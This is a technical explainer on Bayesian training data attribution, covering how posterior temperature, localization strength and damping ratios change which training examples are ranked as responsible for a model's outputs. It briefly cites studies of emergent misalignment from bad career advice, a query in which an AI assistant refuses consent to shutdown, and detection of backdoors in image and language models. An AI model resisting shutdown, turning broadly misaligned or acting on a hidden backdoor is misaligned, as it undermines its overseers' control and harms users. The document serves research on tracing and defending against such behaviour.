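# How posterior temperature, prior strength and localization change which training examples are held responsible for a model's behaviour

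## How can a distribution over model weights show which training examples are responsible?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. Developers use it to debug models and clean datasets, and safety researchers use it to trace harmful behaviour to its source in the data. Bayesian data attribution, a recent branch with older roots in statistics, uses a probability distribution over many slightly different versions of the model instead of the trained model alone. It scores each training example by how the error on that example varies together with the error on the behaviour of interest across those versions. The analyst must choose how wide the distribution is and how tightly to tie it to the trained model, and these choices can change which examples rank highest.

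Language models that are trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice or faulty code, often begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were then misaligned. Reading the examples does little to show which ones are responsible, since all of them are bad advice. Paulo and colleagues scored every example by attribution, removed the highest-scoring fifth and retrained the model. The misalignment rate fell to about 40%. It rose to almost 55% when they removed the lowest-scoring fifth instead, and hardly changed when they removed a random fifth. The effect of removing the highest-scoring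 examples is modest, but the team found no significant difference when they removed the fifth rated most harmful by WildGuard, a separate classifier of harmful text. The attribution scores therefore carried information that the harmfulness ratings missed.

### The classical influence function

The query is the output under investigation. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the loss on a text is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a low loss on a harmful answer means the model is likely to give it. The model's weights w are the numbers that training adjusts, and ℓ_i(w) and ℓ_q(w) are the losses on training example i and on the query. Training looks for weights w* at which the total loss over all n examples is small. The gradient g_i lists the slopes of ℓ_i at w*, one for each weight, and g_q is the same for the query. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives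 of the total training loss. It measures curvature, which is how steeply the loss climbs as the weights move away from w* in each direction.

The obvious test of an example's responsibility is to delete it, retrain the model and see how the query's loss changes. This leave-one-out test needs one training run per example, which nobody can afford for a large model. Statisticians developed a shortcut, the influence function, in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The derivation, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out in full, replaces deletion with a very small change of emphasis. Give example i a weight s_i in the total loss, normally 1. At a minimum the slopes of the total loss cancel out. If s_i rises by a small amount ds, the example adds a pull of g_i ds, and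 the weights must move until the curvature balances it, which happens when H dw = −g_i ds. The weights therefore shift at the rate −H⁻¹g_i, and the query's loss changes at the rate

IF(i, q) = −g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

For a model with a single weight, if g_q = 2, g_i = 3 and H = 100, the influence is −0.06. A second copy of the example would therefore lower the query's loss by roughly 0.06, and deleting the example would raise it by about as much.

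A positive value means that giving the example more weight raises the query's loss. When the query is a harmful answer, the examples responsible for it have negative values, because they lower its loss and so make the answer more likely. Some papers, including *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), report the effect of removing the example instead, which flips every sign.

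The formula is hard to apply to neural networks because it needs H⁻¹. This inverse exists only if no direction is perfectly flat, and large networks have many directions in weight space along which the training loss does not change. Training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum, at a point where the Hessian can have negative curvature, so the balancing argument above no longer holds. The matrix is also too large to compute, with one row and one column for every weight. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that two training runs on the same data give different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. The difference between a run with an example and a run without it, which the formula is meant to estimate, is therefore partly noise.

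To guarantee an inverse, researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the resulting influence estimates describe how the weights would respond to the example under a penalty for leaving their present values and changing the model's present outputs. This is a more local effect than the effect of retraining the model.

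EK-FAC is widely used to carry out the repaired calculation in large networks. It approximates each layer's curvature separately from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then re-estimates the curvature along each direction of this approximation. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influences for models of up to 52 billion parameters. One query showed an AI assistant refusing to consent to being shut down. For a model of 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences only shared words such as "continue" with the query. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a passage of fiction in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay.

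Gradient similarity is a cruder method that drops the Hessian and scores an example by the product of g_q and g_i, or by the cosine of the angle between them. In the bad-advice experiments, Paulo and colleagues found it only slightly worse than EK-FAC at choosing which examples to remove.

### From one model to a distribution of models

The Bayesian approach avoids the inverse. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution φ(w) over weights that represents assumptions made before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability that a model with weights w assigns to the training data. Each loss ℓ_k(w) is a negative log-probability, so the likelihood equals exp(−Σ_k ℓ_k(w)). The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the total probability is one. Most of its mass is on weights that fit the data well and that the prior does not rule out.

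One can also raise the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature (β = 1/T), before multiplying it by the prior. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference. A smaller β, or higher temperature, gives the data less weight and widens the posterior, while a larger β narrows it.

Suppose for now that β = 1, and again give each example a weight s_k:

p_s(w) = exp(−Σ_k s_k ℓ_k(w)) φ(w) / Z(s)

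Here Z(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to explain is the query's loss averaged over this distribution, E[ℓ_q]. Taking the logarithm of p_s and differentiating with respect to s_i gives −ℓ_i(w) from the exponent and +E[ℓ_i] from the constant. The density at w therefore changes at the rate −(ℓ_i(w) − E[ℓ_i]) p_s(w). Multiplying by ℓ_q(w) and integrating over all w gives

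dE[ℓ_q]/ds_i = −E[ℓ_q (ℓ_i − E[ℓ_i])] = −Cov(ℓ_q, ℓ_i)

The sensitivity of the average query loss to one training example is minus the covariance between the query loss and that example's loss under the posterior. This formula contains no Hessian, and its derivation does not require a minimum of the loss.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains why this works by describing the posterior as a collection of possible models, each with some probability. Giving an example extra weight shifts probability from models that do badly on it to models that do well. The average query loss falls if the models that lose probability also do badly on the query. If performance on the example is unrelated to performance on the query, probability still shifts but the average doesn't change.

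The arithmetic is easy to check on a made-up posterior that gives equal probability to just four settings of the weights:

| Loss on | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Minus covariance with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | |
| Example A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| Example B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.05 |
| Example C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |

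According to the formula, a second copy of example A should lower the average query loss from 1.3 to 1.25. Reweighting the four settings exactly, by the factors exp(−0.4), exp(−0.6), exp(−0.8) and exp(−1.0), gives 1.2506. If the query is a harmful answer, A is among the examples that taught the model to give it, B makes the model less likely to give it, and C has no first-order effect, although C's own loss varies.

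Statisticians knew this identity long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) states it as a general theorem about how posterior averages respond to any smooth change in the model or the prior, and traces versions of it back to Diaconis and Freedman (1986). *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (Giordano and Broderick, 2023) uses the covariance with a single observation's log-likelihood, multiplied by the number of observations, as that observation's influence score. The aim was to learn from one simulation, instead of hundreds, how far a Bayesian estimate would have moved with a different sample, for instance an election forecast if the pollsters had reached other people. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) studies the full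 table of covariances between the log-likelihoods of pairs of observations, which is what attribution produces when the training examples are also the queries.

### The factor β

At other temperatures the exponent becomes −β Σ_k s_k ℓ_k(w), and differentiating it brings down a factor of β:

dE[ℓ_q]/ds_i = −β Cov_β(ℓ_q, ℓ_i)

The subscript shows that the covariance itself depends on β. Conventions differ for the factor in front. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is by convention minus the covariance alone, so at temperatures other than 1 it has to be multiplied by β to give the actual sensitivity. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a related quantity, the susceptibility, which measures the response of a posterior average to a shift of the whole data distribution. The factor there is nβ, because such a shift acts on all n examples at once. The paper's definition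 divides by nβ, which again leaves minus a covariance.

The factor multiplies every score alike, so it changes no ranking within one analysis at one temperature, but it matters a good deal when comparing scores across temperatures. Take the single-weight model again, with slopes of 2 and 3, a curvature of 100 and a flat prior. If the training loss is quadratic, the posterior is a normal distribution with variance 1/(100β), and if the two individual losses are linear, their covariance is 6/(100β). The BIF is then −0.06 at β = 1, the same as the classical influence, and −0.6 at β = 0.1. This tenfold difference comes only from the change in temperature, and multiplying by β returns −0.06 in both cases. Correlations, which some analyses report instead of covariances, are free of this factor because they divide each loss by its own standard deviation. That division can also reorder the examples,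 because it removes the advantage of examples whose loss varies a lot.

### The local posterior

A full posterior over the weights of a large network is out of reach of present sampling methods, and it is also not quite what the investigator wants. The harmful answer came from one particular trained model, and the full posterior covers networks that have little in common with it. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine learning conference, therefore keep the distribution close to the trained weights w*. With the inverse temperature written out, their local posterior is

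p(w) ∝ exp(−β Σ_k ℓ_k(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and the local BIF is minus the covariance of the two losses under it:

BIF(i, q) = −Cov_{β,γ}(ℓ_i, ℓ_q)

The new term penalises the squared distance from w*, with a strength γ called the localization strength. In Bayesian terms, it is a Gaussian prior centred at w* with a standard deviation of 1/√γ for each weight. In directions where the training loss is flat, only this term keeps the distribution from spreading without limit. To a first approximation, it has the same effect as damping in the classical formula.

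The standard way to draw the local posterior samples needed to estimate the covariance is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from w*, each step computes the gradient of the loss on a random batch of m examples and scales it by nβ/m to represent the whole dataset at the chosen temperature. It then adds a pull of γ(w − w*) back towards the trained weights, moves a short distance against the sum, and adds random noise with a variance matched to the step size. The noise stops the weights from settling, so they keep moving through the region of high posterior probability. At every step the program records the loss on each training example and each query. After several independent runs, called chains, the covariance between a training example's recorded losses and a query's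 is the estimated influence, up to the minus sign. Kreer and colleagues used four chains of 100 steps for a small image classifier. The samples may not follow the intended distribution, which is a separate source of error.

EK-FAC needs a lot of computation to fit its matrices, but can then score many queries with little more. Sampling for the local BIF needs no fitting stage, but every draw requires a pass over all the training examples and queries in question. On the image classifier, with about 2 million weights, EK-FAC was around five times faster. In a benchmark with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, on language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the local BIF was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for the largest models.

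### How to tell whether the scores are right

The most common measure of an attribution method is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). The experimenter draws many random subsets of the training data, retrains the model on each, and measures the resulting query losses. The attribution method predicts the same losses by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and results, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Kreer and colleagues retrained their classifier on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, and repeated the procedure five times. The local BIF performed about as well as EK-FAC, a little better when the set of examples under study was small and a little worse when it was large, and both beat gradient similarity. On a small language model, Pythia-14M, the local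 BIF scored lowest at 0.11, compared with 0.20 for gradient similarity and 0.22 for EK-FAC, each with a standard deviation of more than 0.1.

These figures may not reliably show how accurate each method is. In the image experiments, all the methods' scores rose and fell together by large amounts from one random seed to the next. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general fail to capture the effects of single examples. The LDS also tests sums of many scores over random subsets, whereas someone investigating a harmful answer cares most about the few highest-scoring examples.

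Sindlinger and colleagues tested that more directly for the classical methods. They removed from a training corpus every sentence with a certain grammatical construction, or every one about a certain fact, and confirmed that a model trained on the rest failed to learn that construction or fact. They then checked whether influence functions, applied to a model trained on the full corpus, ranked the removed sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact.

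### What the user has to choose

The classical formula has no temperature, but a user of the local BIF has to choose β, which sets how strongly the data hold the distribution in place, and γ, which sets how strongly the trained weights w* do. Using the local posterior also means choosing a prior centred at w*, with a width set by γ. A conventional Bayesian prior would have its own width and a centre chosen without looking at the data, often zero. The trained weights, by contrast, depend on every training example. The derivative behind the BIF keeps the centre fixed while the weight on one example changes, whereas retraining would move it.

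Kreer and colleagues treat nβ as a single number to tune, arguing that the effective size of a dataset in ordinary training need not equal the number of examples in it. Across their experiments, nβ ranges from 10 to 2,000 and γ from 300 to 50,000. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, they set nβ to 200 with 47,500 training images, which makes β about 0.004 and the temperature about 240, far higher than in ordinary Bayesian inference. With γ at 10,000, the prior lets each weight move by about 0.01. They write that they "currently lack a rigorous understanding of how to choose" such settings. Since β and γ are part of the definition of the local posterior, drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise for the chosen values but doesn't help choose them.

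## Which examples gain or lose blame when localization or prior strength changes?

As long as the sampled weights stay close to the trained ones, the effective sample size nβ and the localization strength γ affect the ranking of training examples only through the damping ratio, γ/nβ. Some examples change the model in ways the rest of the training data hardly constrain. These can head the ranking when the ratio is low, but they fall far down it when the ratio is high.

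### From two settings to one ratio

Let H̄ be the Hessian of the mean training loss, which is the Hessian of the total loss divided by n. Near a minimum w*, the total loss exceeds its lowest value by about (n/2)(w − w*)ᵀH̄(w − w*). With this expression in the exponent, the local posterior becomes

p(w) ∝ exp(−½ (w − w*)ᵀ(nβH̄ + γI)(w − w*))

where I is the identity matrix. This is a normal distribution centred at w*, and the matrix in the middle is the inverse of its covariance. Taking out the factor nβ gives

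Cov(w) = (nβH̄ + γI)⁻¹ = (1/nβ)(H̄ + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹

Over a small enough region, the losses on example i and on the query are roughly linear, with slopes g_i and g_q. Their covariance is then g_qᵀ Cov(w) g_i, so

BIF(i, q) ≈ −(1/nβ) g_qᵀ(H̄ + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹ g_i

Kreer and colleagues derive this result for β = 1, where γ appears as damping added to the total Hessian. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the same covariances to detect abnormal behaviour in trained models, and write the formula with β and γ as separate parameters. Factoring out nβ leaves 1/(nβ) in front, which rescales all the scores equally, so only the ratio γ/(nβ) inside the brackets can reorder them.

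Multiplying the BIF by β gives the actual sensitivity of the query's loss, −(1/n) g_qᵀ(H̄ + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹ g_i. This is the classical influence function with damping, in the form that *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) uses for a mean loss. To first order, even the size of the corrected score depends on the temperature only through the damping ratio γ/nβ.

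Each direction in the formula contributes the product of the two slopes along it, multiplied by 1/(λ + γ/nβ), where λ is the curvature in that direction. When λ is much larger than the damping ratio γ/nβ, this factor is close to 1/λ, its undamped value. When λ equals the ratio, the factor is half its undamped value. When λ is much smaller than the ratio, the factor is about nβ/γ, whatever the exact curvature.

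As the ratio approaches zero, the scores approach the undamped influence function, if it exists. When the ratio is far above the largest curvature, H̄ no longer matters and the ranking is the same as for plain gradient similarity. γ and nβ therefore determine where the scores fall between these two limits.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) says that damping must be larger than the magnitude of the most negative curvature, because otherwise the quadratic approximation has no minimum. If one direction has curvature −0.5, damping must be above 0.5. At 0.6, that direction gets a factor of 1/(0.6 − 0.5) = 10, so it alone may decide the ranking. More generally, Ma and Nyarko note that more damping makes the calculation more stable but moves its target away from the undamped influence.

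Kreer et al. and Keenan et al. both warn that the normal approximation is not strictly valid for neural networks, because their losses are not quadratic along flat directions. Raising nβ and γ by the same factor makes the approximation more accurate, because it narrows the distribution without changing their ratio. When the distribution is wide, second-order terms can change the ranking of the examples even if the ratio is fixed.

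### Two examples that trade places

Take a model with two weights. The mean loss has a curvature of 1 along the first weight, the sharp direction, and 0.01 along the second, the flat direction. The query's gradient is (1, 0.1), so its loss responds ten times more strongly to the first weight than to the second. Example A has the gradient (1, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Leaving out the common factor 1/n and the minus sign, the influence of A is 1/(1 + γ/nβ) and that of B is 0.1/(0.01 + γ/nβ):

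| Damping ratio | Influence of A | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

Both examples lower the query's loss at every ratio, but the larger share of the blame moves from B to A as the ratio rises. Without damping, extra weight on B moves the model 100 times as far as the same extra weight on A, because the training loss barely rises along the flat direction. The query's loss is only a tenth as sensitive to movement in the flat direction as in the sharp one, so B has ten times A's influence. A ratio of 0.1 raises the effective curvature of the flat direction from 0.01 to 0.11, but that of the sharp direction only from 1 to 1.1. The extra weight on B then moves the model about 9 times as far as the same weight on A would without damping.

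The sign of a score can change for the same reason. An example with the gradient (1, −1) combines A's effect with the opposite of B's. Giving this example more weight raises the query's loss when the ratio is below 0.1 and lowers it when the ratio is above 0.1.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explains that EK-FAC sets the curvature along each direction to the average squared slope of the individual training examples. If the squared slopes along the flat direction average 0.01, at most one example in a hundred can have a slope as large as B's. Along the sharp direction, where they average 1, A's slope is ordinary. B therefore changes the model in a way few other examples do, and lowering the damping ratio shifts blame from common examples like A to unusual ones like B. This matters if a few strange documents are suspected of causing a harmful behaviour, and Keenan and colleagues argue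 that hidden backdoors work mostly through flat directions.

Each row of the table describes a different experiment, so none is correct in general. At a damping ratio of zero, the weights settle completely after the change in emphasis, however far they have to move. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* likens damping to continuing training from w* for a limited number of steps. In a formula from Ma and Nyarko, a push along a direction with curvature λ moves the weights by (1 − (1 − ηλ)^T)/λ after T steps of gradient descent with learning rate η. With η = 0.01 and T = 1,000, this gives A an influence of 1.00 and B an influence of 0.95, close to the tie at a damping ratio of 0.1. With 10,000 steps, A stays at 1.00 and B rises to 6.3. Stopping after T steps therefore acts roughly like a damping ratio of 1/(ηT).

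Damping can occur even if nobody sets a damping term. Many programs compute H⁻¹g_i iteratively and stop early to save time. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping early implicitly damps the result, mostly in directions of low curvature. In the example above, B would lose influence and A would hardly change.

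### The ratios in published work

Studies that use the local BIF usually report nβ and γ separately. Dividing one by the other shows how much the effective damping differs between them:

| Experiment | nβ | γ | Damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreer and colleagues, ImageNet classifier | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Same study, single tokens from the Pile | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| Same study, speed comparison on language models | 30 | 300 | 10 |
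| Same study, CIFAR-10 retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Same study, language-model retraining | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |
| Keenan and colleagues, backdoors in image models | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Same study, images unlike the training data | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Same study, backdoors in language models | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, language models | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

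Neither setting is informative alone. The language-model retraining run has five times the localization strength of the CIFAR-10 run, but its ratio is only a quarter higher. Whether a given ratio is large also depends on the model's curvatures. In a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights, Keenan and colleagues found that 127 directions accounted for 90% of the total curvature. In a network like that, even a moderate ratio exceeds the curvature of nearly all directions.

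In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Kreer and colleagues set EK-FAC's damping to 10⁻⁸, while the BIF's nominal damping, γ/nβ, was 50, or five billion times as strong. The two values are directly comparable because EK-FAC averages its squared slopes over the training examples, so its damping, like γ/nβ, adds to the curvature of the mean loss. If the 10⁻⁸ applied to the total loss instead, it would have to be divided by the 47,500 training images, which would widen the gap further. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) makes a similar conversion, rescaling the damping values for TRAK, a method that compresses gradients by random projection, by the size of the dataset to compare them with those of another method.

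According to the first-order account, EK-FAC should have favoured examples like B in this comparison. The BIF should have behaved much like gradient similarity, unless the classifier has directions with curvatures of about 50 or more. But the BIF and EK-FAC had similar LDS scores, both higher than those of gradient similarity. A few very sharp directions may matter a great deal, the LDS may be too coarse to detect the difference in damping, or the samples may not have followed the distribution the settings describe. Similar scores on this benchmark are weak evidence that the two methods blame the same examples. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the LDS often rises and then falls as damping increases from zero, so less damping does not always give a better score.

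### Summed and averaged token losses

For language models, the meaning of the ratio also depends on whether the loss on a sequence is the sum or the mean of the losses on its tokens, the words and word pieces that the model predicts. For sequences of S tokens, summing makes the loss and its curvature S times as large as averaging does. With summed losses, a given damping ratio therefore damps only as much as a ratio S times smaller would with averaged losses.

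Whether the sampler summed or averaged losses makes a large difference in practice. The language-model retraining run used sequences of 1,024 tokens, so if the sampler summed losses, the ratio of 62.5 corresponds to only 0.06 on the scale of averaged losses. The speed comparison used sequences of 150 tokens, so its ratio of 10 would correspond to 0.07. The retraining run would then have slightly less damping per token than the speed comparison, despite its higher nominal ratio.

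Kreer and colleagues define the loss on a sequence as the sum of its token losses. So does *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which studies how influence changes during training. For the retraining comparison, however, Kreer and colleagues averaged the token losses before computing the scores. The choice between summing and averaging changes the meaning of the damping ratio only when it is made in the loss used for sampling. In the loss used for the covariance, it changes the relative scores of sequences of different lengths. If a sequence of 1,000 tokens and one of 100 tokens have the same average gradient, summing gives the longer one ten times the score, and averaging gives both the same score. A study that reports γ and nβ for a language model therefore also needs to report the sequence length and whether it summed or averaged the token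 losses in each of these two places.

### Priors centred at zero and at the trained weights

Weight decay adds a penalty of (α/2)‖w‖² to the total loss, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred at zero instead of at w*. Like localization, it adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. In the formula for the weight covariance, α/nβ replaces γ/nβ, or is added to it if an analysis uses both terms.

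If w* is a minimum of the training loss, a stronger prior centred at w* narrows the posterior but leaves its peak in place. A stronger prior centred at zero pulls the peak towards zero, where the losses may have different slopes. Suppose a model has a single weight, and its mean training loss is lowest at w = 2 with a curvature of 1. The loss on one example is ½(w − 1.5)², and the loss on the query is ½w². At w = 2 both slopes are positive, so more weight on the example lowers the query's loss. A prior centred at 2, with a damping ratio of 1, halves this influence. A prior of the same strength centred at zero moves the peak to w = 1, where the example's slope is negative and the query's is still positive, so more weight on the example raises the query's loss.

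Weight decay seems to make influence functions more accurate. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained a small network on the Iris dataset of flower measurements with and without weight decay. Without it, the weight changes predicted by the influence function were much further from those that retraining produced. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) removed groups of training examples and found that predictions correlated better with the actual effects under stronger regularization, the general term for penalties such as weight decay.

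These results do not show that a larger γ makes attribution more accurate. Localization changes only the formula, so a larger γ can move the estimate further from what retraining would do. Weight decay is also part of training, so it limits how far the weights move both in the formula and when the model is retrained, and the two results change together.

Many networks involve both kinds of prior. Kreer and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier with a weight decay of 0.0153, then sampled around the result with a prior centred at w*. Training with weight decay stops where the penalty's pull towards zero balances the slope of the training loss, so w* is not quite a minimum of the training loss. If the sampler leaves out the weight decay, as in the definition of the local posterior, the posterior's peak is shifted slightly from w* towards lower training loss. A larger γ keeps this shift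 small.

### Tempering the likelihood alone or the whole posterior

A change of temperature can affect the ranking or leave it alone, depending on what the power β applies to. Consider a posterior whose prior has strength α. Full tempering raises the likelihood and the prior together to the power β, so the exponent becomes

−β(Σ_k ℓ_k(w) + (α/2)‖w − w₀‖²)

where w₀ is the centre of the prior. The strength of the prior is now γ = βα, and the damping ratio is βα/nβ = α/n, which does not contain β. The distribution widens or narrows by the same factor in every direction, and its peak does not move. To first order, the BIF changes only by the factor 1/β, which the usual multiplication by β removes.

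Likelihood-only tempering applies β to the data term and leaves the prior unchanged, so the damping ratio is α/(nβ). Cooling the posterior (raising β) lowers the ratio and gives more blame to examples that act through flat directions. Heating it raises the ratio and brings the ranking closer to gradient similarity. If the prior is centred at zero, the posterior's peak also moves.

Examples A and B have equal influence when nβ is 1,000 and γ is 100, which makes the ratio γ/(nβ) 0.1. Heating the likelihood alone by a factor of 100 reduces nβ to 10 and raises the ratio to 10, so A has about nine times the influence of B. Cooling it by a factor of 100 instead lowers the ratio to 0.001, and B has about nine times the influence of A. Full tempering would also change γ, to 1 in the hot case and 10,000 in the cold one, so the ratio would stay at 0.1 and the two examples would have equal influence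 at all three temperatures.

Kreer and colleagues' definition of the local BIF with a temperature uses likelihood-only tempering, because β does not multiply the localization term. Varying nβ at a fixed γ therefore changes both the temperature and the damping, so it is impossible to tell which one caused a change in the ranking. Varying γ in proportion to nβ isolates the temperature.

Part of the data for such a test may already exist. Kreer and colleagues tried nβ values from 100 to 3,000 and γ values from 1,000 to 100,000 on CIFAR-10. In four of their combinations, with nβ at 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000, γ is ten times nβ, which gives a damping ratio of 10. Under the first-order formula, all four should rank the training images in the same order. Any systematic difference between these rankings would have to come from higher-order effects or from the sampler.

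### Covariance or correlation

The damping ratio also governs rankings by correlation, but in a different way. Writing M for (H̄ + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹, the correlation is to first order

Corr(ℓ_i, ℓ_q) ≈ g_qᵀMg_i / √(g_qᵀMg_q · g_iᵀMg_i)

The temperature again affects the scores only through the damping ratio. For a single query, g_qᵀMg_q is the same for all examples, so only g_iᵀMg_i, which reflects how much the example's own loss varies, can change their order, and it cannot change the sign of any score.

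In the two-weight model, using correlation instead of covariance removes B's advantage. At a damping ratio of zero, B's covariance is ten times A's, but so is the standard deviation of its loss, so both correlations are 0.71. At a ratio of 0.1, where the covariances tie, the correlations are 0.95 for A and 0.30 for B. At a ratio of 10 they are 0.99 and 0.10, close to the cosine similarities of the gradients. Ranking by correlation therefore never puts B above A, while ranking by covariance does so at any ratio below 0.1.

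Researchers have practical reasons for preferring correlation to covariance. Kreer and colleagues use correlation for their qualitative comparisons because a few examples with highly variable losses can dominate the covariances. Lee and colleagues found it more stable than covariance when tracking influence during training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* uses it to compare two versions of the same training example, one with the original response and one with a rewritten response, on the same sampled weights. Keenan and colleagues found that losses on abnormal inputs tend to vary more when the weights change, which can obscure the pattern they want to detect.

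The disadvantage of correlation is that it discards the size of the effect, because the lengths of the gradients cancel out in Keenan and colleagues' derivation. An example with the gradient (0.001, 0) has the same correlation with the query as A, although removing it would change the query's loss only a thousandth as much as removing A would. Correlation is suitable for finding examples that the model treats like the query. Covariance is in principle the better guide for deciding which examples to remove from a dataset, because it estimates the size of the effect.

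Keenan and colleagues also tried a compromise, the concordance correlation coefficient, which is lower when two losses differ in their mean or variance. Across 25 combinations of image dataset and backdoor attack, it scored 0.928 on a measure of defence that runs from 0 to 1, while ordinary correlation with the same grouping of images by class scored 0.910. On CIFAR-10 alone, ordinary correlation scored higher, 0.963 to 0.938. Information about variance helped on some datasets and hurt on others, but the task was to detect backdoored inputs, not to find the training examples behind them.

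Using correlation also makes the scores independent of whether token losses are summed or averaged over a sequence, because dividing a sequence's loss by its length does not change its correlation with anything. The choice still affects sampling, because it changes how strongly a given damping ratio limits movement along flat directions.

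## Why can the same example look harmful at one temperature and helpful at another?

A training example can raise a query's average loss (harmful) in a narrow posterior and lower it (helpful) in a wide one, even if the damping ratio γ/nβ is the same in both. In a narrow posterior, the score depends mainly on whether the example pulls the model towards the query's target or away from it. In a wide one, it depends more on how much the example narrows the range of predictions, which can lower the average query loss whatever the example's label. Because "helpful" only means lowering the query's loss, the helpful examples are the ones responsible when the query is itself a harmful answer.

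### The second-order term

To widen the posterior at a fixed damping ratio, divide nβ and γ by the same number. The weight covariance Σ = (nβH̄ + γI)⁻¹ then grows by that factor in every direction. The first-order formula keeps only the slope of each loss. Keeping the curvature as well adds a second term:

BIF(i, q) ≈ −g_qᵀΣg_i − ½ tr(H_qΣH_iΣ)

H_i and H_q are the Hessians of the two individual losses, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Kreer and colleagues derive the formula for β = 1 without localization, but the calculation is the same for any normal distribution centred at w*. Products of a slope and a curvature average to zero because a step and its opposite are equally likely under such a distribution.

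Σ appears once in the first term and twice in the second, so making Σ ten times as large multiplies the first term by ten and the second by a hundred. Multiplying the BIF by β gives the actual sensitivity, in which the first term no longer depends on temperature but the second still grows in proportion to it.

In a linear model with squared error, no loss curves downwards, so the trace cannot be negative and the second term shifts every score in the helpful direction. In a deep network, individual losses can curve downwards in some directions, so the term can have either sign. The full expansion also contains products of one loss's slope with the other's third derivative, which grow as fast as the second term. Kreer and colleagues note that the first-order term dominates as the number of training examples grows, because Σ shrinks. But Σ depends on nβ and γ, so when β is very small, the first-order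 term may not dominate even with a large dataset.

### A regression in which the sign changes

Take a model with a single weight w and inputs that all equal 1, so that its prediction is always w. The loss is half the squared residual, where the residual is the prediction minus the target. At the trained weight, the query's residual is 0.1, so the prediction is slightly too high. The training example's residual is −1, so for this example the prediction is much too low. If the posterior is normal with variance s², the covariance of the two losses is exactly

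Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_q) = −0.1s² + 0.5s⁴

The three posteriors below all have a damping ratio of 1 and differ only in temperature:

| nβ and γ (equal) | s² | First-order part | Second-order part | Covariance | More weight on the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | −0.002 | 0.0002 | −0.0018 | raises the query's average loss |
| 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | has no first-order effect |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.2 | 2 | 1.8 | lowers the query's average loss |

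The query's average loss is ½(0.1)² + ½s², where the first term comes from the error of the average prediction and the second from the uncertainty around it. Suppose the example's weight increases slightly, by an amount that equals ε after multiplication by β. The average of w rises by εs², which adds 0.1εs² to the loss by increasing the error of the average prediction. The variance of w falls by εs⁴, which lowers the loss by 0.5εs⁴. At s² = 2, uncertainty accounts for 1 of the total loss of 1.005, so narrowing the posterior matters far more than moving its centre.

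The narrowing does not depend on the example's target. A second example with a residual of +1 pulls w in the right direction for the query, and its covariance is 0.0022 in the narrowest posterior and 2.2 in the widest. The two examples' scores have opposite signs at the low temperature but are similar at the high one, even though their targets pull the model in opposite directions.

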